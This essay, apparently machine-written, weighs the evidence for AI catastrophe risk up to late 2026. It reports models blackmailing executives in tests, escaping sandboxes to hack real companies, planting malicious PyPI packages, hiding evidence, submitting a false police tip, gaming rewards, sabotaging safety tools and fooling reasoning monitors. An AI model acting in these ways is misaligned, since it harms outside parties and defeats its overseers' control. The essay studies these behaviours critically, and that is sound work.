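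Turner and his colleagues proved that states with more options have at least as much power for most sets of rewards, and that moving towards them is usually the best choice. In a simplified example, an agent can either switch itself off or walk through a door to nine other states, and it will stay for good in whichever state has the highest reward. If ten different rewards are assigned to the states at random, being off has the highest reward one time in ten, so the agent avoids switching off the other nine times. "Most" in these theorems counts the ways to rearrange the rewards and is not based on a sample of real AI systems.

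Thorstad objects that the theorems concern a much milder claim than the argument for catastrophe requires, which is that AI systems would want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Turner and his colleagues proved a result about keeping options open, and only conjectured that agents would go on to gather resources at everyone else's expense.

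He also shows that a designer could easily reverse the result by replacing the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent can only count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has 90 states and the door still leads to nine, the highest reward is in Dreamland 90 times out of 99. The theorem then implies that most agents would choose to count sheep forever. Either this is an easy solution to the problem, or a clever agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, in which case counting states was never a good way to predict what it would do.

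Thorstad's last objection, that developers do not give an AI system random goals when they train it, seems the most important. A person's values are not random either. Thorstad would help an old lady across the street and would not rob her. Each further crime he could commit, such as blackmailing or murdering her, adds more ways of shuffling his values that would make him a criminal. It does not make him any more likely to be one, because his upbringing did not shuffle his values.

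That is a good reply to the theorems, but it doesn't establish what training does produce. Thorstad's evidence on this point is weaker than the rest of his paper. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already old, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model understood the question, but a chatbot's answer about an imaginary case is weak evidence of what a much more capable system would do with a real opportunity.

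Another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, found that artificial agents may tend to keep their options open, but he denied that this has to threaten anyone. Disempowering humanity could close off options, for instance by leaving the agent with fewer others to deal with. He concluded that a few general assumptions about rational agents cannot show that AI will seek power in a dangerous way, and that the argument needs more detail about what these agents are like.

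Tarsney (2025) agrees with much of this in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* but thinks the critics go a little too far. He drops Turner's assumptions about rewards and considers an agent with unknown goals that tries to get the best result on average. If one choice gives the agent everything another choice offers and more, the agent is more likely to take it. To that extent, power is useful for almost any goal.

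Most real choices involve a trade-off, though, and then the theory often makes no prediction. One of Tarsney's proofs compares two lotteries, illustrated here with ten possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out one outcome, and the other nine become equally likely. In the second, it can make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that would be content with anything except a single disaster should choose the first lottery, because it can rule the disaster out, while the second leaves a 1 in 12 chance of it. An agent that cares about only one outcome should choose the second, because its chance of success is 1 in 4 rather than 1 in 9. If we don't know an agent's goals, we can't predict its choice by asking which lottery offers more power.

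Tarsney makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent of this kind could do no better than absolute power, whatever it wanted, and coming close would be nearly as attractive. The theory therefore makes a clearer prediction about an AI system with a good chance of near-total control, unless the system expects to do very well anyway or would have to sacrifice much of what it wants in the attempt. The theory predicts much less in a world of many rivals where even the strongest has no hope of such control. He adds that one agent's power need not come at another's expense, although it probably will when the two want different things and neither gives way.

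Researchers have partly met the demand for a model by writing down their assumptions, and critics have used these to find weak points, as Cowen wanted. Thorstad's demand does well on the tests of good faith. He says exactly which claim lacks support and what kinds of assumptions might support it, and researchers could investigate those assumptions before any catastrophe. He also doesn't claim that AI is safe.

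None of the models can show what goals training gives to capable systems. Carlsmith's third and fourth steps depend on those goals, which we can learn about only by studying the systems themselves.

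## What has been observed in AI systems by late 2026

Until the summer of 2026, nearly all the evidence of AI systems acting against their operators' wishes came from constructed tests. Then two leading developers disclosed, little more than a week apart, that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. No AI catastrophe has occurred, so critics who say that the risk of one lacks observational evidence are still strictly right, but researchers can now examine experiments, accidents and part of a mechanism.

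### Constructed tests

In a 2025 study called "Agentic Misalignment", Anthropic researchers gave 16 AI models control of the email at a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the model read that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose him in 96 percent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent. According to Anthropic's summary, reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models from every major developer in the study sometimes resorted to blackmail, corporate espionage or similar conduct.

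When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's, the models did not blackmail the executive. The blackmail was therefore a response to the situation, not a random error. The 96 percent figure is easy to misread. The Jerusalem Post describes misconduct in as many as 96 percent "of tested scenarios", but the researchers ran a single scenario many times. They also designed that scenario to make blackmail attractive, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail anyone in an ordinary office.

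In work published in *Nature* in 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the answer didn't mention. They then asked the model open questions on subjects other than programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. About 20 percent of its answers to a selected set of these questions were malicious. For example, it wrote that AI should enslave humans and gave dangerous advice to a bored user. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the same questions.

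Betley and his colleagues also trained a copy of the model on secure code, and it behaved normally. So did a copy trained on the same flawed code with the requests rewritten so that the user asked for insecure examples for a class. The flawed code alone therefore can't explain the change, which seems to depend on whether the code looks like help or like a trick on the user. This is good evidence that a narrow fault in training can alter a model's behaviour widely, in ways its trainers didn't choose. But the researchers introduced the fault on purpose, and they mostly measured what the model said.

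### Lessons from ape language

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) argues that many researchers looking for "scheming" in AI are repeating an old mistake. In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists taught signs to apes and believed they were close to talking with another species. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, but nobody had worked out how often an ape making signs more or less at random would produce a phrase like that. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it.

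Summerfield and his colleagues, who worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found similar weaknesses in the AI research. Much of it relied on anecdotes. In one famous example, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and falsely told him it was blind, but a researcher had suggested the website and done the browsing. Other studies lacked a useful comparison. In one, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did, which may show only that models follow instructions. In another, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 percent of its games against a strong chess program. Rewriting the board is plainly cheating, but the researchers' definition of a hack also covered moves that were merely unexpected, which might just have been poor play.

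Some results also sound worse than they are because of the story around them. A model told both to finish its task at all costs and to shut itself down may waver between the two. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a model might waver in the same way if it were told to recommend one dessert and then told that another was better, and nobody would call that a threat to humanity. They compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without becoming one.

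The blackmail study is open to much of this criticism. Its published report describes a scenario that put strong pressure on the model and ruled out other ways of reaching its goal. Betley's experiment is less open to it because it had proper control groups, and because the fault came from training rather than from a role the model had been asked to play.

Summerfield and his colleagues accept that badly specified rewards produce unwanted behaviour and that models could copy schemes from the human writing they learn from. They don't say that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models. They deny that a contrived scenario can show how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use. In IARC's terms, a constructed test can help identify a hazard but is a poor way to measure a risk.

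Barnett and his co-authors at Mechanize raised a different objection, that the misconduct in these tests is human and not alien. Anthropic's later research partly supports this. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports the company's conclusion that the blackmail originated in internet text that portrays AI as evil and anxious to survive. If so, the models learned the behaviour from people's stories about machines. Anthropic also says it has removed the behaviour from its newer models, as Barnett and his co-authors would predict.

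But a model that passes an old test may still misbehave in other situations. In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic describes agents that altered records, hid a change to some code, mislabelled a transcript and coached a human to act on their behalf. Good results are also harder to trust when a model suspects it is being tested. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of runs when it wrote that the situation was real, and in under 7 percent when it wrote that it was a test.

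### Accidents during testing

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped an isolated test environment by using a previously unknown software flaw. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs, where it found three incidents. It found a fourth in August, in runs the first search had missed, and published a longer assessment of all four in September.

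All four happened during hacking exercises in which the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from an invented target. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but because of a configuration error they did. Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and it tried to find cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number so that it could get one. When that failed, it found a free email service that PyPI hadn't blocked. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to get into a real security company's database.

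Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into unrelated accounts but stopped after identifying them as real. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the record of that run, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

Anthropic at first attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were inside a simulation. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model wrote. Summerfield and his colleagues had warned against this kind of inference a year earlier, though in this case it had made the incidents look less serious rather than more serious.

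Anthropic changed its mind after an experiment in which its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from different points in the incident and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it mostly continued the attack. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, which saw each piece of evidence without the rest of the record, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. The experiment is much better evidence than an anecdote because the researchers changed one thing at a time and recorded what happened.

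The company also checked the four incidents for more serious problems and found no goals beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between agents and no attempt to hide what the models had done.

A separate case was less reassuring on the last point. The UK AI Security Institute had given Mythos 5 a similar exercise, with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual safeguards against hacking switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. Christiano described the worst of this behaviour in his Toronto lectures. Field reports that the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and tried to hide the evidence from the project's maintainer. It created a second agent to pose as an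 ordinary user and vouch for the code, and it hacked the maintainer's email.

### Incidents outside hacking exercises

The models in Anthropic's four incidents had been told to hack, and Anthropic thought their behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use. But its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes milder cases from a wider range of work. In some, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server or got around a restriction to reach data that required payment. In others, it used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool or submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.

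One of those forms went to the police. On July 18 Anthropic had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in its form to suggest that it might have information about a case. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of this only when Anthropic told them almost twelve weeks later. They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

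Anthropic called most of these cases "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't complete a task as given. It judged the real-world effects minimal and the cases much less severe than the break-ins. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. None of the cases came from customers' use of Claude, so they are weak evidence of how common such behaviour is in public use. They show that a model can overstep its limits without anyone asking it to hack.

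The break-ins and the false tip count as observational evidence in a modest sense, because nobody planned the harm and it affected people outside the test. They most resemble case reports in medicine, in which a doctor describes one patient's illness without a comparison group.

These cases don't give a meaningful rate either, because the rate varies widely with how many of the runs gave the model an opportunity to do harm. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or one in 23,500. After finding the fourth, the company searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. That makes seven runs in 481 million, or one in 69 million, but an automatic scan had flagged only 9.2 million of those transcripts for possible signs of internet access. In the UK institute's exercise, the rate was more than one in five.

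The search also showed how easily such incidents can go unnoticed. The fourth happened in January, and nobody found it for seven months. Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Before the summer of 2026, a skeptic could have said that no Claude model had ever broken into a real company during a test, and no known incident would have contradicted the claim.

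LeCun's explanation, that the sandboxes were leaky, fits some of this evidence. Anthropic's models got out through a connection that people had left open by mistake. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that its review of recent evaluations run inside its own sandbox software found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside systems. OpenAI's models, however, had to find a way out. A better sandbox would have prevented the damage, but it would not have changed what the models were willing to do once they were online.

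### The mechanism, step by step

In their lectures, Hinton and Christiano attributed such behaviour to the way developers train models. As Field paraphrases them, training gives a model an incentive to get a high score rather than to help people, and more complex systems are learning to game the grading. In principle, each step from there to a catastrophe can be checked separately, as a chemist could check the steps by which a brazier kills.

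The first step, that developers reward a score that stands in for what they want, describes the training method. Ample evidence also supports the second, that models sometimes learn to raise the score without doing the job. The bicycle program that rode in circles in 1998 was an early case, and even Summerfield and his colleagues, who are not easily convinced, cite a large literature on the problem.

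In the third step, a habit of gaming spreads into other kinds of misconduct. Anthropic tested this in a study published in November 2025. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Claude's development that they knew it could cheat on. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that the model then hid its intentions, cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do any of this. When asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable removed most of the wider misconduct, though the model still cheated. As in Betley's experiment, the habit that spread seems to have been doing something forbidden.

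Some evidence supports a fourth step, in which attempts to stop the gaming teach models to conceal it. In another experiment, researchers penalised a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning. The model learned to leave the subject out but kept cheating. Anthropic also found that one of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. This monitor reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and it would have failed because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation persuaded the monitor too.

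Still, gaming doesn't clearly explain the best-known cases. Anthropic traced the blackmail to internet text. It also looked for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single cause. Examples appeared in training but did not become more common as training went on, as they should have if the rewards were directly encouraging them. So researchers have shown in an experiment that gaming can cause wider misconduct, but not that it caused the incidents that worried people most. Epidemiologists face a similar problem, since a chemical that causes tumours in mice isn't necessarily the cause of a particular patient's cancer.

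No one has observed the last step, from gaming to a lasting loss of human control. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes Christiano's definition of a takeover, in which AI systems "call the shots" and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. For that to happen, a system would need aims that outlast a single task and enough ability to defeat organised opposition, and its developers' repairs would have to have failed. Anthropic found no aims beyond the task in its four incidents. In a 2025 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models of that summer posed no significant risk of contributing to a catastrophe through their own actions, though those models were much less capable than today's.

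Christiano expects repairs to the grading to help for the next few generations of models, according to Patel's summary of their interview. He worries mostly about what happens after that. In the interview he put the risk of a takeover within a year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and in Toronto he said it would be "something like a coin flip" over three years if development continued as fast as possible. Experiments on today's models can't confirm those numbers, because they depend on how quickly AI improves and whether the repairs keep working.

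### What researchers believe

People sometimes cite surveys of AI researchers in place of the missing observations. In the 2024 survey by the research group AI Impacts, released in 2026, more than half of researchers gave catastrophe at least a 10 percent chance. They answered before any of the incidents described above, and Alexander thinks the figures would probably be higher now. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

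*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the group's previous survey, shows how much such answers depend on the question. The 2,778 researchers surveyed gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about every occupation instead, they gave an even chance by 2116. The two dates were 69 years apart, though they should have been close together because occupations are made up of tasks.

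Wording had a smaller, but still large, effect on answers to questions about disaster. The journal version, by Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, reports that between 38 and 51 percent of researchers, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. It also reports that 68 percent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Someone can expect a technology to turn out well and still see a one in ten chance of disaster, so quoting only one of the two figures gives a misleading picture of what researchers think.

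Only about 15 percent of the researchers invited to that survey took part, so people with strong views may be overrepresented. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts responds to criticisms of its methods and says misunderstandings have led people to underestimate the survey's robustness. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a different criticism, that speculation about the far future distracts from discrimination and other harms AI already does. This objection is about priorities, so it would apply even if the survey's numbers were exactly right.

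The evidence for a consensus on climate change came from published conclusions about something scientists had measured. In 2004 Naomi Oreskes examined 928 abstracts of scientific papers on global climate change and found none that rejected the view that people were causing the recent warming. AI Impacts instead asked people for their best guess about an event that may never happen, and expertise in building AI doesn't necessarily make anyone good at forecasting its effects on the world.

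The survey is also not independent of the experiments. The researchers who answer such surveys have read about many of those experiments, so counting both as separate evidence would count some of it twice.

### The evidence beside that for smoking

The Surgeon General's committee had far more to work with in 1964 than anyone assessing AI catastrophe has now.

| Evidence | Smoking, by 1964 | AI catastrophe, by late 2026 |
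|---|---|---|
| Cases of the harm | 1,833 lung cancer deaths among cigarette smokers in seven cohort studies, where about 170 were expected | None |
| Relative risk | About 11 | Nobody can calculate one |
| Dose and response | Among British doctors, 7 deaths per 100,000 non-smokers and 166 per 100,000 of the heaviest smokers | No curve |
| Effect of stopping | Much lower death rates among men who had quit | Retraining reduces some misconduct in tests |
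| Experiments on stand-ins | Tar caused tumours in mice, but inhaled smoke mostly failed to | Blackmail, cheating and the spread of bad training in current models |
| Lesser harms | Abnormal cells in smokers' airways | Break-ins, a false police tip |
| Mechanism | Carcinogens found in smoke, with the steps to a tumour unknown | Gaming found in training, with the steps to a lasting loss of control unobserved |

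The lower rows look more alike than the upper ones. For both smoking and AI, researchers had stand-in experiments that critics could call artificial, and an incomplete account of the mechanism. The 1964 committee didn't have to rely on these because it had data on deaths among smokers, but the case for AI catastrophe has to rely on them, together with theory.

The closest AI equivalent of a dose-response curve would be misconduct that rises steadily with capability, and the evidence so far doesn't show that. In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A skeptic can fairly cite this drop as a sign that repairs are working, and Anthropic has some evidence that its training changes caused it. But the company is cautious about that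 interpretation because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly this time, that the exercise was a simulation.

The lesser harms are also harder to interpret than they were for smoking. Pathologists who found abnormal cells in smokers' airways could compare them with tumours they had seen. Nobody has seen an AI takeover, so nobody can tell whether a break-in during a test is an early stage of one or a different kind of accident.

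The incidents are still relevant. Suppose that break-ins like those of 2026 were 90 percent likely to have happened by now if the theory of AI catastrophe is right, and 45 percent likely if it is wrong. The likelihood ratio is 2, so someone who had given the theory a 20 percent chance should raise that to 33 percent, and someone who had given it 1 percent should go to about 2 percent. LeCun would presumably say that leaky sandboxes and obedient agents made break-ins equally likely whether or not the theory is right, in which case the incidents shouldn't change anyone's estimate. The experiment on Mythos 5 counts against that explanation, because an agent that was only following orders in what it took to be a simulation should have stopped when the evidence suggested it wasn't in one, but Mythos 5 mostly continued.

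## Who doubts, who warns and who holds the evidence

Much of what the public knows about the break-ins of 2026 comes from the companies whose models carried them out. Tobacco companies never reported on cigarettes this way. Like Exxon, they told the public something more comforting than what they heard from their own scientists. Baum thought AI companies might also spread doubt because they have a similar profit motive, but several of the largest now warn that their own products could cause a catastrophe. An explanation of denial based on profit should also account for these warnings.

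### Companies that warn about their own products

In November 2025 Dario Amodei told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that he talks so much about what could go wrong with AI because AI companies could otherwise end up like the cigarette companies, which knew about dangers and kept quiet. Fortune reports that he was also "deeply uncomfortable" that a few people at a few companies were making the decisions, and that he answered "no one" when the interviewer asked who had elected him. According to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, some people in Silicon Valley accused him of exaggerating the risks to help his business. Amodei replied that people could already check some of what Anthropic said, and that the rest would depend on the future.

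Two months later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei still wanted only limited rules. He wrote that the time for much more significant action might come, but that this would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". Most of the people whom Casper and colleagues criticise for demanding evidence could agree with that statement.

The attack on Hugging Face helped to change Amodei's mind. That September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He thought a more capable swarm with the same faults could have done catastrophic damage.

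He proposed that each company give outside evaluators employee-level access, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that their governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Within two days the leaders of other large AI companies had joined the call, as Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*.

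Amodei had said what kind of evidence was missing, and he changed his position when he thought it was available, which the tobacco companies never did. But one of his warnings will be hard to check. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm could be capable of taking over the internet. If no swarm does, people will still disagree about whether one could have.

### Warnings as advertising

Some critics think the warnings are good for business. Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, makes the most careful version of this argument. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026), he writes that companies hoping for trillion-dollar stock market launches need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation. The implication is that AI this powerful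 can surely handle routine work such as answering a customer's email. His argument doesn't require anyone to be lying. He calls the warnings part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not", and grants that the risks may be real.

He also points out that researchers and executives issued very similar warnings in an open letter in March 2023, before investors put hundreds of billions of dollars into the industry. The letter didn't scare investors away, but their spending is weaker evidence that it attracted them, because the models also improved a great deal in those years.

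Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, accuses the executives of having "engineered a slow-motion panic" just before a share sale that could value Anthropic at trillions of dollars. He thinks the AI companies are probably unprofitable, and notes that they face fierce competition from one another and from cheaper Chinese models that anyone can download. A company in that position would benefit if people believed its product was uniquely powerful and only a few firms could be trusted with it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, adds that since its first safety policy Anthropic has concentrated on possible future catastrophes and neglected ordinary errors and misuse. She says the company used a "veneer of safety" to market itself.

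Alexander calls such stories "clearly false". He argues first that experts with no company to promote are just as worried. Yoshua Bengio turned to activism in 2023, the year Hinton left Google to warn about AI. Others risked or gave up money to speak out. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, which could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic.

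Second, Alexander argues that some executives were worried long before they had anything to sell. In 2013, when Amodei had no job in technology, he joined a long discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about how to prevent a disaster from superintelligence. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he told a podcast that he hoped organisations developing AI could be made to cooperate on safety. He also hired an ethics adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of AI laboratories to avoid a "catastrophic" arms race. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money.

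These facts are strong evidence that Amodei didn't invent his fears to sell Claude. They also make Stoller's claim that the panic was engineered to sell shares less likely. According to an editor's note on Stoller's article, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in the same week as Amodei's essay that it would be "ill-advised" for OpenAI to sell shares to the public just then. That would be an odd thing to say if OpenAI had started a panic to sell them.

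But Alexander's evidence does not refute Serazio's argument, because a sincere belief can also be good advertising, and a company can choose which of its beliefs to publicise and when. Alexander is also a little too confident that the researchers in the AI Impacts survey are independent. He describes them as mostly academics with no company affiliation, but Casper and colleagues cite evidence that most computer science professors have at some time worked for a large technology company or taken money from one. It is hard to say which way these ties would bias the survey answers.

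Researchers have tested the related charge that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, who found that people exposed to such talk became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about the harm AI already does. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, also finds the charge largely unsupported, since attention to current problems has held steady or grown. So ordinary people seem able to worry about both. A legislature can pass only so many bills, so it has less room to address both. Zoe Lofgren complained that SB 1047 largely ignored discrimination and deepfakes. The experiment has little bearing on her complaint, which was about what lawmakers put in a bill.

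### Rules that suit the largest firms

The more serious suspicion is of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. In 2025, Yann LeCun, then at Meta, accused Anthropic of seeking this, as Fortune reported. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives general reasons to expect capture in AI: the largest firms have more money than the public and more reason to influence the law, and they understand a fast-changing technology better than its regulators do.

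Even a well-meant rule can help large AI companies. If a law required safety audits that cost $20 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than 0.05% of its revenue on them, based on the annual rate of $45 billion that Bregman gives for May 2026. A start-up with $40 million in revenue would spend half.

There is a precedent in tobacco too. Philip Morris supported the 2009 law that gave the US Food and Drug Administration power to regulate cigarettes. Its rivals called the law the Marlboro Monopoly Act, because its advertising restrictions would help the best-selling brand stay ahead. Public health groups also supported the law, so a rule can benefit the largest company and still be worth having.

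The best way to judge the charge is to look at what a company asks for. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside the companies. It would also set speed limits to stop AI from taking over its own development completely, and pace the most advanced work. The speed limits and pacing would bind the leading companies most tightly, the opposite of what a simple theory of capture predicts.

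The rules could still protect those companies, because limiting the speed of development makes it harder for anyone to overtake them. Amodei wrote in his September essay that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He also wants the United States to keep its export controls on China, which would hinder some of the cheap competitors Stoller mentions. Amodei has other reasons for both proposals, including the fear that an authoritarian state will build powerful AI first. But the rules could entrench his company whatever his intentions, so Alexander is wrong to dismiss the possibility of capture along with the conspiracy.

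### The same comparison, aimed at the industry

Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist, compares the AI industry itself to the tobacco industry. In *We've been here before!* (Guest, 2026), published in February, she writes that AI companies lie to sell their products, as other companies have done many times, and that there is good reason to think they do so knowingly. She also objects to the idea that machines think, and quotes a scholar who in 1987 attributed public myths about AI partly to the way computers seem to blur the boundary between people and machines. Someone who regards machine intelligence as a myth is likely to see a warning about superintelligence as another exaggerated claim about the product.

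Guest cites research on a ten-year campaign for "sound science" that Philip Morris began in the 1990s to create controversy over evidence that environmental toxins cause disease. The tobacco industry later tried to write the idea into law. Casper and colleagues fear that "evidence-based" AI policy will serve the same purpose. They and Guest cite the same study of industry money in universities.

Yet people use this history to reach opposite conclusions about AI. Yampolskiy compares those who play down its power to tobacco's defenders, while Guest compares those who play it up to them. Both assume that companies will say whatever is profitable, which is often a sound assumption but doesn't show how powerful AI is. Their charges of knowing deception also share a weakness, since both infer what AI companies privately believe largely from what other industries did.

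### Lobbying, money and undisclosed ties

AI companies have also acted in ways that more directly resemble the tobacco industry's conduct. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for a new agency to license the most powerful models. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that the federal government rather than California should regulate such risks. That argument is respectable, but a company risks little by asking for regulation in general terms, and how it responds to an actual bill is better evidence of what it will accept. The watchdog group Public Citizen was harsher in August 2026, accusing the industry of blocking regulation and then warning the public about cyberattacks, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* (2026).

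Information capture turned out to be weaker in US AI rulemaking than many scholars expected. Legal scholars use the term for a company overwhelming officials with technical material that only it can produce. A company could do this through public comments, which US agencies usually have to invite and consider before issuing a rule. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of information capture in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. In comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups. Universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited significantly more research and law.

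Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone give little support to the theory of information capture. However, they counted sources and did not measure influence, and they mention earlier research in which businesses had a disproportionate effect on final rules. Comments are also only the public part of lobbying, and an executive who can telephone a senior official may not bother to cite sources in a comment.

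Undisclosed ties are a clearer case. When Bommasani and his sixteen co-authors called for strong evidence before major regulation, five of the seventeen didn't disclose their ties to companies that regulation might affect. One was a vice president of AI research at Meta, and others had co-founded firms such as Databricks and World Labs. In October 2024 they added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but Casper and colleagues point out that it didn't name them. This was a real lapse in an article meant to influence policy, though less serious than the hidden ties in the dispute over the p53 gene, because most of these jobs were public knowledge.

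Company funding of universities is harder to judge. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) begins with the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964. By 1986 the Council could boast that it had spent more than $130 million on independent research, which had produced nearly 2,600 papers. But most of the money went to work unrelated to tobacco's effects on health. The people who chose the projects, usually lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous and looked for ones that might blame lung cancer on something else, such as keeping pet birds. The spending was also useful in court. At a 1990 trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools that the Council had supported.

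Abdalla and Abdalla then looked for similar connections in computer science. At NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, all but one of the workshops on ethics or fairness from 2015 to 2019 had at least one organiser who worked, or had recently worked, for a large technology company. The exception featured the heads of AI at four big banks. Another conference, on the social effects of technology, took money from Google in each of its first three years. Leaked documents showed that Google's public relations staff had told the company's scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research.

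These figures are evidence of close contact, which is different from bias. An engineer who understands a system is a natural choice to help run a workshop on its ethics. Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that the companies set out to distort research, which they say they cannot prove. Their figures also predate 2020 and mostly concern fairness and privacy. Research on AI catastrophe also depends on a few sources of money, including the AI companies and philanthropists who already take the danger seriously.

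### What Anthropic kept back

Secrecy matters more at AI companies than it did at tobacco companies because outsiders have less access to the evidence. Doll and Hill could count deaths among smokers without the industry's permission, but an outsider who wants to know how fast AI is improving itself, or how a model behaves before its release, needs data that only the developer has.

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic gave METR a large amount of unpublished information about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so readers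 can't properly check that judgement. Anthropic said the material was confidential and might help its competitors move faster.

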